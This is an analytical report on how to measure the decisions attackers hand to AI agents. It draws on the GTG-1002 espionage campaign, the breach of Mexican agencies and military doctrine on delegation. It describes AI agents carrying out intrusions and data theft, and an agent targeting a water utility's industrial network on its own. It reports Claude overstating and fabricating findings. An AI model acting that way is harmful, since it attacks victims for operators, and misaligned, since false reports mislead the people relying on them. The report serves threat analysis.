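# Measuring how much operational decision-making attackers delegate to AI agents

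## What it means to hand an attack's decisions to an AI agent

Delegated autonomy is the set of decisions that a human attacker, called the operator, leaves to an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal that a person has set. Since 2025, criminals and state-backed groups have used such agents to break into networks, steal data, extort money, spy and run influence campaigns. The operator still makes some of the decisions in these attacks, and analysts disagree about how to measure the division. The same attack can look almost wholly automated or firmly under human command, depending on the measure.

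An operational decision is a choice during an attack that changes what the attackers do, to whom, or with what effect. Examples include picking a victim and setting the amount to demand. Typing a command that follows more or less automatically from the previous result usually doesn't count. An AI agent makes a decision in this sense when several courses of action are open and its output determines which one the attack takes, regardless of what goes on inside the model.

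### How an agent works

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement to the 1970s and find that leading companies still emphasize different properties. OpenAI defines agents by the results they achieve, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes that they "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's definition is more useful for measuring delegation because a fixed script can also accomplish a task unattended, but nobody would say it makes decisions.

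An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a record of everything that has happened so far, and it produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is one action through software, such as running a command or opening a page. A surrounding program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and passes the record back to the model, which produces the next tool call. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished, or until it reaches a limit on time or money. It may also pause at an approval step, where the agent must wait for a human's consent before it acts. A session is one complete run of the loop, from the operator's opening instruction to the last output. A long attack may take dozens of sessions, some in parallel.

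Scaffolding is the code, tools and stored instructions around a model that let it chain steps together. An operator can write decisions into it before an attack. For example, a stored instruction that confines the agent to companies in one country is a human decision, even if the operator wrote it weeks earlier. So the absence of a person during a session does not show that the agent chose the target.

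### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through the same stages. Attackers first find targets by choosing organisations and looking for weak points in the systems those organisations expose to the internet. They then get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. Next, they spread to more machines and more powerful accounts until they reach something of value. They take the data they want by copying it to computers they control. Finally, they profit by demanding a ransom, selling the data or, if they work for a spy service, reading it.

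MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, divides an attack more finely. Packt's *MITRE ATT&CK®*, a textbook chapter, lists the catalogue's 14 tactics in order, from reconnaissance and initial access, through lateral movement (roughly the spreading stage), to exfiltration (the theft of data) and impact. Investigators use the catalogue to describe different intrusions in the same terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied it to 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI use in all 14 tactics and in 482 sub-techniques.

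Anthropic picked those accounts because it had enough detail to map them, so the figures are a poor guide to the typical attacker. The figures also don't measure delegation. An entry under exfiltration means that AI played some part in taking data, but ATT&CK doesn't record whether the agent or the operator decided which data were worth taking.

### Capability, autonomy and delegation

Accounts of AI-enabled attacks often do not distinguish between what an agent can do, how long it runs on its own, and which decisions its operator leaves to it, although these can vary independently.

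Capability is what an agent can do in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds simulated networks for these tests. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion. It also solved expert-level hacking challenges 73 per cent of the time, though it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. By 1 December 2026, two models had solved AISI's hardest test range, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urging organisations to reassess their risk.

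Tests like these indicate what an operator could sensibly hand over. They don't show what criminals actually hand over, because no criminals took part. The two are easy to confuse. Csernatoni and Pawlak, for instance, treat Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release as evidence that the line between AI-assisted operations and autonomous capability is fading. But that compares what attackers have done with what a model can do.

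Autonomy is how long an agent runs without human input, measured in hours or in tool calls between human messages. Lassiter and Bent instead define it as a capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it a capability rather than a measure of one particular run. An agent can also run unattended while a person still directs it in every important respect. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that only 17,000 people operated these accounts, an average of nearly ninety agents each.

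Delegation refers to the decisions that a particular operator left to the agent in a particular attack. It does not follow from the other two properties. An operator may keep a decision that the agent could make well, perhaps because a mistake would have serious consequences, or may hand over one that the agent makes badly. A five-minute session in which the agent picks the victim involves more delegation, in at least one respect, than a week of unattended work against a victim the operator named.

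Attackers probably delegate some decisions by default, because an operator who never thinks about a choice leaves it to the agent. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues on people who use agents for legitimate purposes. Participants were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when a human had to take over. Attackers may be no clearer about their role.

The three can differ widely, as in this invented case. An operator picks a mid-sized freight company, gives an agent its name and asks for the customer database. The agent runs a thousand commands overnight. The network is simple, and any competent sequence of steps would have led to the same database. In the morning the operator reads the agent's summary and decides to demand a ransom instead of selling the records. The agent was capable enough for the job and worked alone for nine hours, but the operator made the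 only two choices that mattered, whom to attack and what to do with the data.

Suppose an investigator counts every command and each of those two choices as one step. The agent then accounts for 1,000 of the 1,002 steps, or 99.8 per cent. If the operator instead asks the agent to find any company worth robbing and to get what it can for the data, the agent makes both choices as well. Its share rises by only a fifth of a percentage point, to 100 per cent, even though the operator has now handed over the direction of the crime as well as the labour. In real cases, a few of the thousand commands will usually have changed the outcome too, and someone has to judge which ones.

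### Why the question became pressing in late 2026

Two official accounts of real attacks, published eight days apart, gave the distinction practical importance. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, is the latest in a series of reports on attackers' use of AI. In its subtitle, Google says that agentic threat activity has crossed "a significant threshold". Google's shorter announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), makes a stronger claim in the heading "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The announcement also promotes Google's own defensive product, which is a reason to rely on the evidence rather than the heading.

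Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Russian-speaking hackers ran what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from end to end. The attackers' system linked several agents and went from researching software flaws to breaking in without human involvement. Until then, Google's analysts had mostly described attackers who used AI to speed up work that people still directed.

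This is strong, direct evidence of autonomy but much weaker evidence of delegation. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, but Otto does not say who chose them. The operators may have supplied a list, the agents may have picked the sites, or the pattern may simply reflect which sites ran vulnerable software. A configuration file included instructions for its user on where to enter access keys, so the designers expected a person to set up the system. "No human in the loop" describes the run, not any decisions people made before it began.

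NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, describes the wider pattern. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The attackers relied on "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made scaffolding that security professionals had built to test defences. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

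The NCSC compares the frameworks with human attackers almost entirely in terms of labour. The frameworks work faster, search more exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. The agency saw no new weaknesses being exploited, and it judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks left the intruders with a foothold for further "agent- or human-driven activity". A measure of delegation would have to establish whether an agent or a human drove that activity in each case.

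There is some reason to expect people to keep control of the larger aims. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considered AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. But a group can keep a goal such as making money and still let an agent choose the victims.

Writers disagree about which attacks to call autonomous, though they seem to differ less over the facts than over what the word should measure. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute date the "first documented autonomous cyber attack" to September 2025, fourteen months before Google announced a first of its own. The date fits GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which humans still stepped in at four to six decision points per intrusion, according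 to ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*. The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, used "semi-autonomous" for an incident that matches the same description. It added that no one had yet reported an attack that was fully autonomous from end to end, according to *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*.

Operators who still choose each victim and settle each ransom themselves can run only as many attacks at once as their attention allows. If they hand those choices to an AI agent too, the limit becomes the price of computing, and an investigator who looks for a human order behind each attack may not find one.

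### Four views on what to measure

Some analysts measure delegation by the share of actions or working time that the AI accounts for. Others ask who had authority over the few choices that shaped the attack, however many commands the agent ran. Sceptics doubt that attackers delegate judgement at all, and see the documented cases as a great deal of automated work under human direction. Still others would measure harm rather than autonomy, by how much more damage attackers do with an agent than they would have done without one.

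## The view that delegation is the share of work the AI does

The most direct way to measure delegation is to calculate, from the record of an attack, what fraction of the actions, commands or working time came from the AI agent. This fraction is called the action share.

Counting actions has two advantages. A log of tool calls already lists the agent's actions one by one, so two people who apply the same rule to the same log should get the same number without having to guess what the operator was thinking. A count can also show change over time. The AI's share of actions would have risen with each change in how attackers used Anthropic's Claude models during 2025. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, describes these changes in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March, attackers were copying and pasting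 from chatbot conversations. After Anthropic released Claude Code, its agent for programming work, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, one group had the agent carrying out intrusions.

The best argument for the measure, though, is about labour. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that the steps of an intrusion take human operators hours or days, and that the slowest stages limit the speed of the whole campaign. An agent that takes over those stages removes that limit. The security company Irregular concludes in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that a general-purpose model with the right scaffolding and ordinary security tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team.

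If an attack takes H hours of human labour without an agent and h hours with one, the share of labour saved is 1 − h/H, and the same people can run H/h times as many attacks. A saving of 80 per cent lets them run five times as many, 90 per cent ten times, and 99 per cent a hundred times. A rise of a few percentage points near the top of the scale can therefore matter more than a large rise in the middle. However, H is hypothetical. No log records the hours people would have spent on an attack they never had to do by hand, and analysts usually count something else instead.

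### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known action share comes from the case of GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it believes is Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It published the case in November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and a shorter announcement of the same title. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

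The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that broke each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate instances of the model and tracked progress over several days. A person first entered a target, and the agent mapped its systems with little guidance, often for several victims in parallel. The agent looked for weaknesses and wrote up what it found. It then stopped while a human decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, the agent collected passwords and worked out which systems each would open, while humans reviewed what it had collected and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

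The agent had the most autonomy during data theft. Against one technology company, it searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value, and a human approved the final selection. In Anthropic's example of such a theft, a human reviewed the agent's findings only after it had downloaded the results and set up persistent access. The agent also documented everything as it went, and Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams.

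Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at four to six decision points per campaign, a figure ISACA also reported.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated them. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented publicly available information as discoveries. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check every claimed result. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that such errors may explain why so few of the 30 attempts succeeded.

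If delegation is measured by counting actions, the AI's share can rise because the AI is performing badly, since a failed action counts as much as a successful one. An agent that tries twenty wrong passwords adds twenty actions to its total, where a more competent agent might have added one.

### Where the 80 to 90 per cent comes from

Anthropic inferred the share from the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns, and did not publish a tally of actions. At the peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also took in much more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic takes as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen material and not writing explanations for a person to read.

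A rate of several requests a second is good evidence that nobody was approving each step, since no one can read and approve requests that fast. It is poor evidence for any particular percentage, because ordinary network scanners also work far faster than people can type, and they make no decisions. mbgsec (2025) annotated the report and asked how Anthropic had arrived at the percentages, whether by lines of code or by the importance of the work. Anthropic doesn't explain this in its published account.

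Anthropic also changes the unit from one statement to the next. In the full report, it credits the AI with 80 to 90 per cent of "tactical operations" in one place and of "all tactical work" in another, and puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In the announcement, it credits the AI with 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". These are different quantities. The campaign, for example, includes choosing the victims and building the framework, which are hardly tactical work.

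Activity patterns can also point the other way. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. An agent that could run a campaign alone would not need to keep office hours. The most likely explanation is that it kept reaching points where it needed a person, and no one was available outside working hours.

Anthropic gives usable figures only for time, in two examples. In the first, the agent worked for one to four hours on finding a weakness, getting in and exploring, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The human's share of the total time was therefore between 0.8 per cent (the shortest review with the longest run, 2 minutes out of 242) and 14 per cent (the longest review with the shortest run, 10 minutes out of 70). In the second example, the agent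 spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes on review and approval. The human's share was between 1.4 per cent (5 minutes out of 365) and 14 per cent (20 minutes out of 140).

Only the highest human shares in the examples fall within Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent human effort. If both sets of figures are right, the operators must have spent a lot of time on work the examples leave out. That work may well have included checking, since ten minutes is not long to validate up to four hours of work by an agent that sometimes makes things up. Either the operators did most of their checking outside those ten minutes, and the human share was larger than the examples suggest, or they approved a lot without checking it.

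Building the framework could also count as part of the work. Klein called it the hardest part of the system and "human intensive", according to CyberScoop. Including it can change whether the human or the AI did most of the work. In an invented example, people spend 600 hours building the framework, and each target then takes ten hours of the agent's time and half an hour of a human's. Without the building work, the human share is 5 per cent. If the 600 hours are spread over 30 targets, each target takes another 20 hours of human labour, and the human share is 67 per cent. Over 300 targets, it falls to 20 per cent. The human share of each attack therefore falls as the operators reuse the framework, even if they do exactly the same thing each time.

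Outside experts disagreed about the estimate. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubts the 90 per cent figure because chaining the phases of an attack without human validation is still difficult, and people had to correct the hallucinated credentials by hand. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks themselves trivial but finds it alarming that the AI largely orchestrated them itself.

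Whether Claude did 50 or 90 per cent of the work matters for the labour an attack requires. If the percentages describe hours saved, an operator can run twice as many attacks at 50 per cent and ten times as many at 90 per cent. Even going from 80 to 90 per cent, both Anthropic's own figures, doubles the number of attacks. Live Science reports that most of the experts thought the significance of the case did not depend on whether the share was 50 or 90 per cent, and that may be right for the general warning.

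### The breach of nine Mexican government agencies

The second major case is much better documented. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority, the electoral institute and Mexico City's civil registry. The security company Gambit Security described the breach in February and published a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) lists the losses from Gambit's report, including 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil records. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, according to a news story quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack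 Mexican Government*.

The Mexican case is useful for measurement because, as Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) explains, researchers recovered the evidence from servers the attacker controlled. The material included a record of 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI executed, over 34 sessions. By contrast, Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 through its own monitoring and published no technical indicators that outsiders could check.

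Claude Code worked interactively with the attacker on the intrusions. GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 of the tax authority's servers into 2,597 reports, which the attacker used to give Claude new tasks. Gambit estimates that Claude generated and executed about 75 per cent of the remote commands.

The same record supports several other action shares. Counting every prompt as a human action and every AI-executed command as an AI action gives the AI 5,317 of 6,405 actions, or 83 per cent. Adding GPT-4.1's reports to the AI's side raises its share to 88 per cent. If the 5,317 commands are the 75 per cent in Gambit's estimate, about 1,770 remote commands came from somewhere else. Counting those and the prompts as the attacker's own work lowers the AI's share from 83 to 65 per cent.

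| Unit of the count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote commands | Gambit's estimate | about 75% |
| Prompts and AI-executed commands | 5,317 ÷ 6,405 | 83% |
| Prompts, AI-executed commands and GPT-4.1 reports | 7,914 ÷ 9,002 | 88% |
| Prompts and all remote commands, if the 5,317 are the 75% | 5,317 ÷ 8,177 | 65% |
| AI-executed commands per prompt | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | 4.9 |

None of these is wrong, but none is the natural choice, because neither a prompt nor a command represents a fixed amount of work. Some of the attacker's prompts asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems, according to SOCRadar, and Claude refused or questioned others. Gambit recovered more than 400 attack scripts, and a single command that launches a script can set off a lot of activity. At one point Claude edited a script eight times in seven minutes, which could be counted as eight actions or one task.

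Counting lines of code would raise the AI's share further. In *AI in the Breach*, Dragos, an industrial security company that helped Gambit investigate one of the nine intrusions, attributes the attacker's central tool, a 17,000-line script, entirely to Claude. The share would fall if the count included the attacker's preparation. SOCRadar notes that the attacker was working from November, before the first major activity, on a project structure, prewritten prompts and patterns of approved commands, which a count of what happened in the 34 sessions leaves out.

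The number of commands per prompt may be the most informative of these figures. On average the attacker sent a new prompt after about five commands, with 32 prompts per session and some 120 per agency, and so was working closely with the agent. The GTG-1002 operators seem to have stepped in far less often, with hours of agent work between approvals. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic counted only critical decision points and Gambit counted every prompt, and an average can hide long unattended runs. Even so, the difference in supervision looks large, while the headline shares of 75 per cent and 80 to 90 per cent make the two cases look alike.

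The measure was supposed to allow comparison across cases, but it does so only if the units match. Gambit's figure for the winter after September 2025 is lower than Anthropic's for that month, but there is no good reason to believe that attackers had begun to delegate less. The same Check Point Research digest contains another figure of roughly 80 per cent, which is the share of the work that a researcher credited to Claude after finding a 13-year-old software flaw. That figure is one person's impression of a collaboration, so it isn't comparable to the share in GTG-1002, even though the number is the same.

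The intrusion that Dragos examined shows how a count can miss an important decision. The attacker, who had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems, asked Claude to gather information across the office network of the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Claude found a server that linked this network to the industrial side, identified it as a strategically significant target without being told what it was, and ran a large automated attempt to log in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. Like the two choices in the freight company example, the step that turned a data theft into an attempt on a city's water infrastructure takes up very little of a log.

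### Whether saved labour matters if humans decide

Critics of the 80 to 90 per cent figure object that the volume of requests is the wrong measure of delegation in the GTG-1002 campaign. Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, argues that the agent automated "grunt work" while people set the objectives, structured the campaign and made every strategic decision. In military terms, they provided the commander's intent, a statement of purpose that leaves subordinates to choose the means. Paganini wrongly describes the operations as simulated and the AI as specially trained for attacks, but the argument doesn't depend on either mistake.

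SmartBrief's *The agentic shift* makes the point more sharply, saying that humans provided "100% of the strategic intent and critical decision-making", and credits that claim to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The institute's collection of expert comments, The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025), doesn't contain it. Its summary emphasises that AI is reducing the human effort needed for sophisticated operations.

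An AI can do 90 per cent of the tactical work while people make 100 per cent of the strategic decisions, because the two percentages have different denominators. But whether people made every strategic decision depends on what counts as strategic. Claude judged which of the stolen records had intelligence value, and the operators who approved the final selection chose from what Claude presented to them.

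Jason Healey, one of the institute's contributors, in effect replies in The Strategist that if Chinese state groups can automate large parts of an intrusion, their weaker teams can hit more targets at lower cost, which leaves the best operators free for the hardest ones. His argument applies whether a human or the AI picks the targets. Healey also expects some people to dismiss the case as basic automation and responds that a start-up with comparable success in defence would be worth $5 billion.

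The reply is a good one, but it supports a narrower claim than the published percentages suggest. The hours AI saves let attackers run more attacks, but neither Anthropic's share of tactical work nor Gambit's share of commands measures hours saved. The closest figure is Klein's remark to CyberScoop that the GTG-1002 work would have taken a team of about ten. One operator in place of ten would save 90 per cent of the labour, and two would save 80 per cent, which happens to match Anthropic's range. However, Anthropic doesn't give the number of operators and refers to them in the plural. The number is also unclear in the Mexican case, where Check Point Research describes a single operator and Live Science a small group, and the labour saved per person depends on which is right.

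How much an agent adds also depends on what it is compared with. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had really accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling", CyberScoop reports. Mitrokotsa likewise thinks existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. A hypothetical attack might take 100 hours by hand, 40 with ordinary automated tools and 10 with an agent. Compared with working by hand, the agent saves 90 per cent of the time and allows ten times as many attacks. Compared with the tools hackers already use, it saves 75 per cent and allows four times as many. That is still a serious increase, and the second comparison is fairer because professional hackers stopped doing everything by hand long ago.

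Hours saved also don't measure how people use the time they still put in. Two operators who each spend ten minutes per victim have saved the same labour, even if one uses the time to choose what to steal and the other to restart a crashed server. Only the first has kept what military writers call a reserved decision, one that a commander does not delegate.

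## The view that authority over decisions is what counts

Another way to measure delegation is to ask who had the authority to make each decision. Armed forces have long experience of dividing up that authority. Commanders have to send people where they can't supervise them, with orders that may soon be out of date, so military manuals explain which decisions to delegate, which to keep, and why. If attackers follow the same logic, they will delegate urgent, reversible decisions first and keep the choice of victim for themselves.

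### Mission command

Mission command is the US Army's name for leaving decisions to the subordinates best placed to make them. The doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the idea to Prussian officers who rebuilt their army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. They had realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The US military still teaches the approach, which the National Defense University's *Joint Force Leadership* (2026) defines as "decentralized execution based on mission-type orders".

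The Army's reasons for delegating are that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle and that nobody could keep up with the number of decisions. Both reasons also apply to an operator with agents inside thirty networks.

The Army lists seven principles. Competence, mutual trust and shared understanding describe the working relationship that makes delegation safe. Commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative are the means of delegating. Risk acceptance is necessary because a commander who lets others decide has to accept some of their mistakes.

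Commander's intent is a brief paragraph that states the purpose of an operation and the situation the commander wants at the end of it. Commanders write it themselves and keep it short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Subordinates may depart from the plan only in ways that serve the intent.

Mission orders tell subordinates what result to achieve and leave the method to them. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant ordered William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, then get as far into enemy territory as he could and damage its resources for war. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman, though he asked to see it as early as possible. An AI agent told to get the customer database of a named freight company has received much the same kind of order. An agent told to rob any company it can has a goal with almost no limits, and it chooses the target as well as the method.

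Under disciplined initiative, the Army requires subordinates to follow their orders until the orders no longer fit the situation, then do whatever best serves the commander's intent and report it when they can. Who decides depends mainly on urgency. If there is time, subordinates describe the new situation, recommend a course and let the commander respond. If an opportunity is about to disappear, they act. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, provided they stay within the intent. Authority over the same choice can therefore pass from the commander to a subordinate as urgency increases, and counting actions would not detect that change.

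Commanders also vary their control within a single operation. In an air assault, the commander plans the flight and landing closely because they need exact timing, but the plan for the ground fighting afterwards needs less detail. Averaging the commander's control over the whole operation would therefore not describe either phase accurately.

### How commanders mark the decisions they keep

A commander decides how much to delegate and identifies reserved decisions, which no subordinate may make. Commanders mark these decisions in writing, in several ways, which helps outsiders measure delegation.

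US law gives a combatant commander, who runs American forces in a region or a field such as cyberspace, a command authority that the commander may not delegate. The Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a guide from the directorate that trains US joint headquarters, distinguishes this from two narrower kinds. Operational control includes assigning tasks and designating objectives, and a combatant commander may delegate it. Tactical control covers only the local direction of movements. A subordinate can thus receive the right to choose objectives, within a purpose that someone higher up has set. Each level sets targets for the level below, so the choice of target does not always stay at the top.

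A decision point is an event or a place on the battlefield that calls for a tactical decision by the commander. Byerly explains in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* that it indicates when a decision is due but does not dictate what to decide. Planners link each decision point to the information the commander will need. The Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020) gives examples of decisions that a senior headquarters might prepare for in this way, such as committing the reserve, shifting the main effort or withdrawing.

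The J7 trainers also warn that a headquarters slows its subordinates down when it keeps demanding information about decisions it has already delegated. So the reports people ask for are evidence of which decisions they mean to make. An operator who instructs an agent to stop and report once it finds a way in, as the GTG-1002 operators did, probably intends to decide personally whether to break in. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people also ask for reports out of curiosity. The Joint Staff J7 separates information for decisions from "wake-up criteria", the events a commander just wants to know about.

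Rules of engagement set out when and within what limits forces may fight. They permit force without ordering it, so commanders add guidance on what their forces should do within those limits. The attacker in the Mexican case prepared patterns of approved commands in advance, and these seem to have worked like rules of engagement. They limited what the agent could do but left choices to be made within those limits.

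Commanders can also require more senior approval for actions they expect to do more harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and obtained approval for all of them. Rumsfeld may have examined each one closely, or he may have approved them with little scrutiny. The air commanders may also have proposed only strikes they expected him to accept. The approvals alone don't show how much he decided.

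Governments have reserved authority over offensive cyber operations for especially senior officials. President Obama's 2012 directive, which Edward Snowden leaked, required specific presidential approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as loss of life or serious economic damage. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with rules that let the Defense Department approve more operations itself. The Joint Staff J7 notes that closely held authorities make it hard to write rules of engagement for cyberspace.

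Reserving decisions for a superior slows them down. According to a February 2025 article from the Marine Corps Association, the Marines' way of delegating authority is slow and depends on good communications, and adversaries exploit the delay. Opponents, as well as overworked commanders, therefore create pressure to move decisions down the ranks. Attackers racing against defenders face similar pressure to delegate.

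### Three forms of delegation

Commanders have at least three ways to divide authority over a single act. They can require a subordinate to get approval before acting. They can use command by negation, as navies do when defending groups of ships, where the subordinate announces an intended action and carries it out unless the commander objects. They can also set a standing rule, such as the weapons control status that governs when air defenders may fire. "Hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, "tight" allows fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and "free" allows fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

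The differences show up when a missile crew tracks an aircraft that isn't attacking it and the commander doesn't respond.

| Arrangement | The aircraft is known to be hostile | Nobody knows whose aircraft it is |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The crew waits | The crew waits |
| Weapons hold | The crew holds its fire | The crew holds its fire |
| Weapons tight | The crew may fire | The crew holds its fire |
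| Weapons free | The crew may fire | The crew may fire |
| Command by negation | The crew announces its choice and acts on it | The crew announces its choice and acts on it |

An operator can divide authority over an agent in the same ways. If the agent finds a database on a victim's network, approval before action means that it reports the find and waits. Under command by negation, it announces that it will start copying in ten minutes, then does so unless the operator objects. A "weapons tight" rule would let it copy only databases that match a description the operator wrote, and a "weapons free" rule would let it copy everything the operator had not excluded. The same copying command may appear in the log in all four cases, so to find out who had authority, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if the operator had done nothing.

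The U.S. Army treats a version of command by negation as normal practice. As far as possible, subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander specifically denies permission. This only works if the commander can read the report, understand it and object in time, though it can look like close supervision even when they can't. If thirty agents each announce four intended actions an hour, the operator has thirty seconds for each action. If the operator is asleep, the agents have full authority, even if the operator formally has a veto.

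Choosing which rule applies is also a decision, and often a bigger one than whether to take any single shot. U.S. Air Force doctrine lets the area air defence commander delegate to the tactical level the authority to set weapons control status. An officer who may switch from "tight" to "free" has far more authority than one who may only fire under whichever rule applies. For an AI agent, the equivalent question is who wrote the permissions and whether the agent could change them.

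### Decision rights, formal authority and real authority

Researchers who study command call these arrangements allocations of decision rights, which set out who is entitled to make which decisions. *C2 by Design*, by Conley, Freeman and colleagues, lists the allocation of decision rights first among three variables that define an approach to command and control. The other two are how the participants interact and how information is distributed among them.

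Alberts and Hayes (2006), in *Understanding Command and Control*, distinguish command from control by who can change the intent. Command sets the intent, roles, limits and resources. Once an operation has begun, control can adjust almost all of these within the bounds command has set, but only command can change the intent.

This gives a test for the attempt on the water utility near Monterrey. If the attacker wanted only data, trying to log in to the utility's industrial systems changed the purpose of the intrusion, and whoever chose to do it was exercising command. If the attacker wanted access to anything valuable, the attempt was an adjustment within existing bounds. An investigator would need the attacker's prompts to determine what the attacker wanted and whether the attacker approved the attempt.

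Even when it is clear who has the right to decide, someone else may decide in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Who has real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who knows much less than a subordinate will usually accept the subordinate's proposal, because overruling it without that knowledge could make things worse.

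In their model, the boss learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite option, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his favourite, which gives her a fraction α of B on average. Before the cost of informing herself, her expected gain is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

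and the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose an operator with one victim knows enough to judge 80 per cent of the agent's proposals, and the agent is well informed 90 per cent of the time. The agent then has real authority over 18 per cent of the decisions (0.2 × 0.9). If the operator takes on thirty victims and can judge only 10 per cent of the proposals, the agent's share rises to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), even though the operator still approves every proposal and keeps all formal authority.

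A better agent also gives the operator less reason to check. In the model, the gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B, which falls from 0.75B when α and e are both 0.5 to 0.19B when both are 0.9. Real authority may therefore move to agents as they improve, without anyone deciding that it should.

However, Aghion and Tirole assume that an uninformed subordinate admits it and recommends doing nothing. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes fabricated findings instead. Suppose that an uninformed agent always recommends something and that the operator loses L by following the advice. The gain from checking becomes (1 − αe)B + (1 − e)L. With α and e still at 0.9 and L at five times B, the gain rises from 0.19B to 0.69B. Checking is therefore worthwhile when acting on a fabricated answer would do a lot of damage, even if fabrications are fairly rare.

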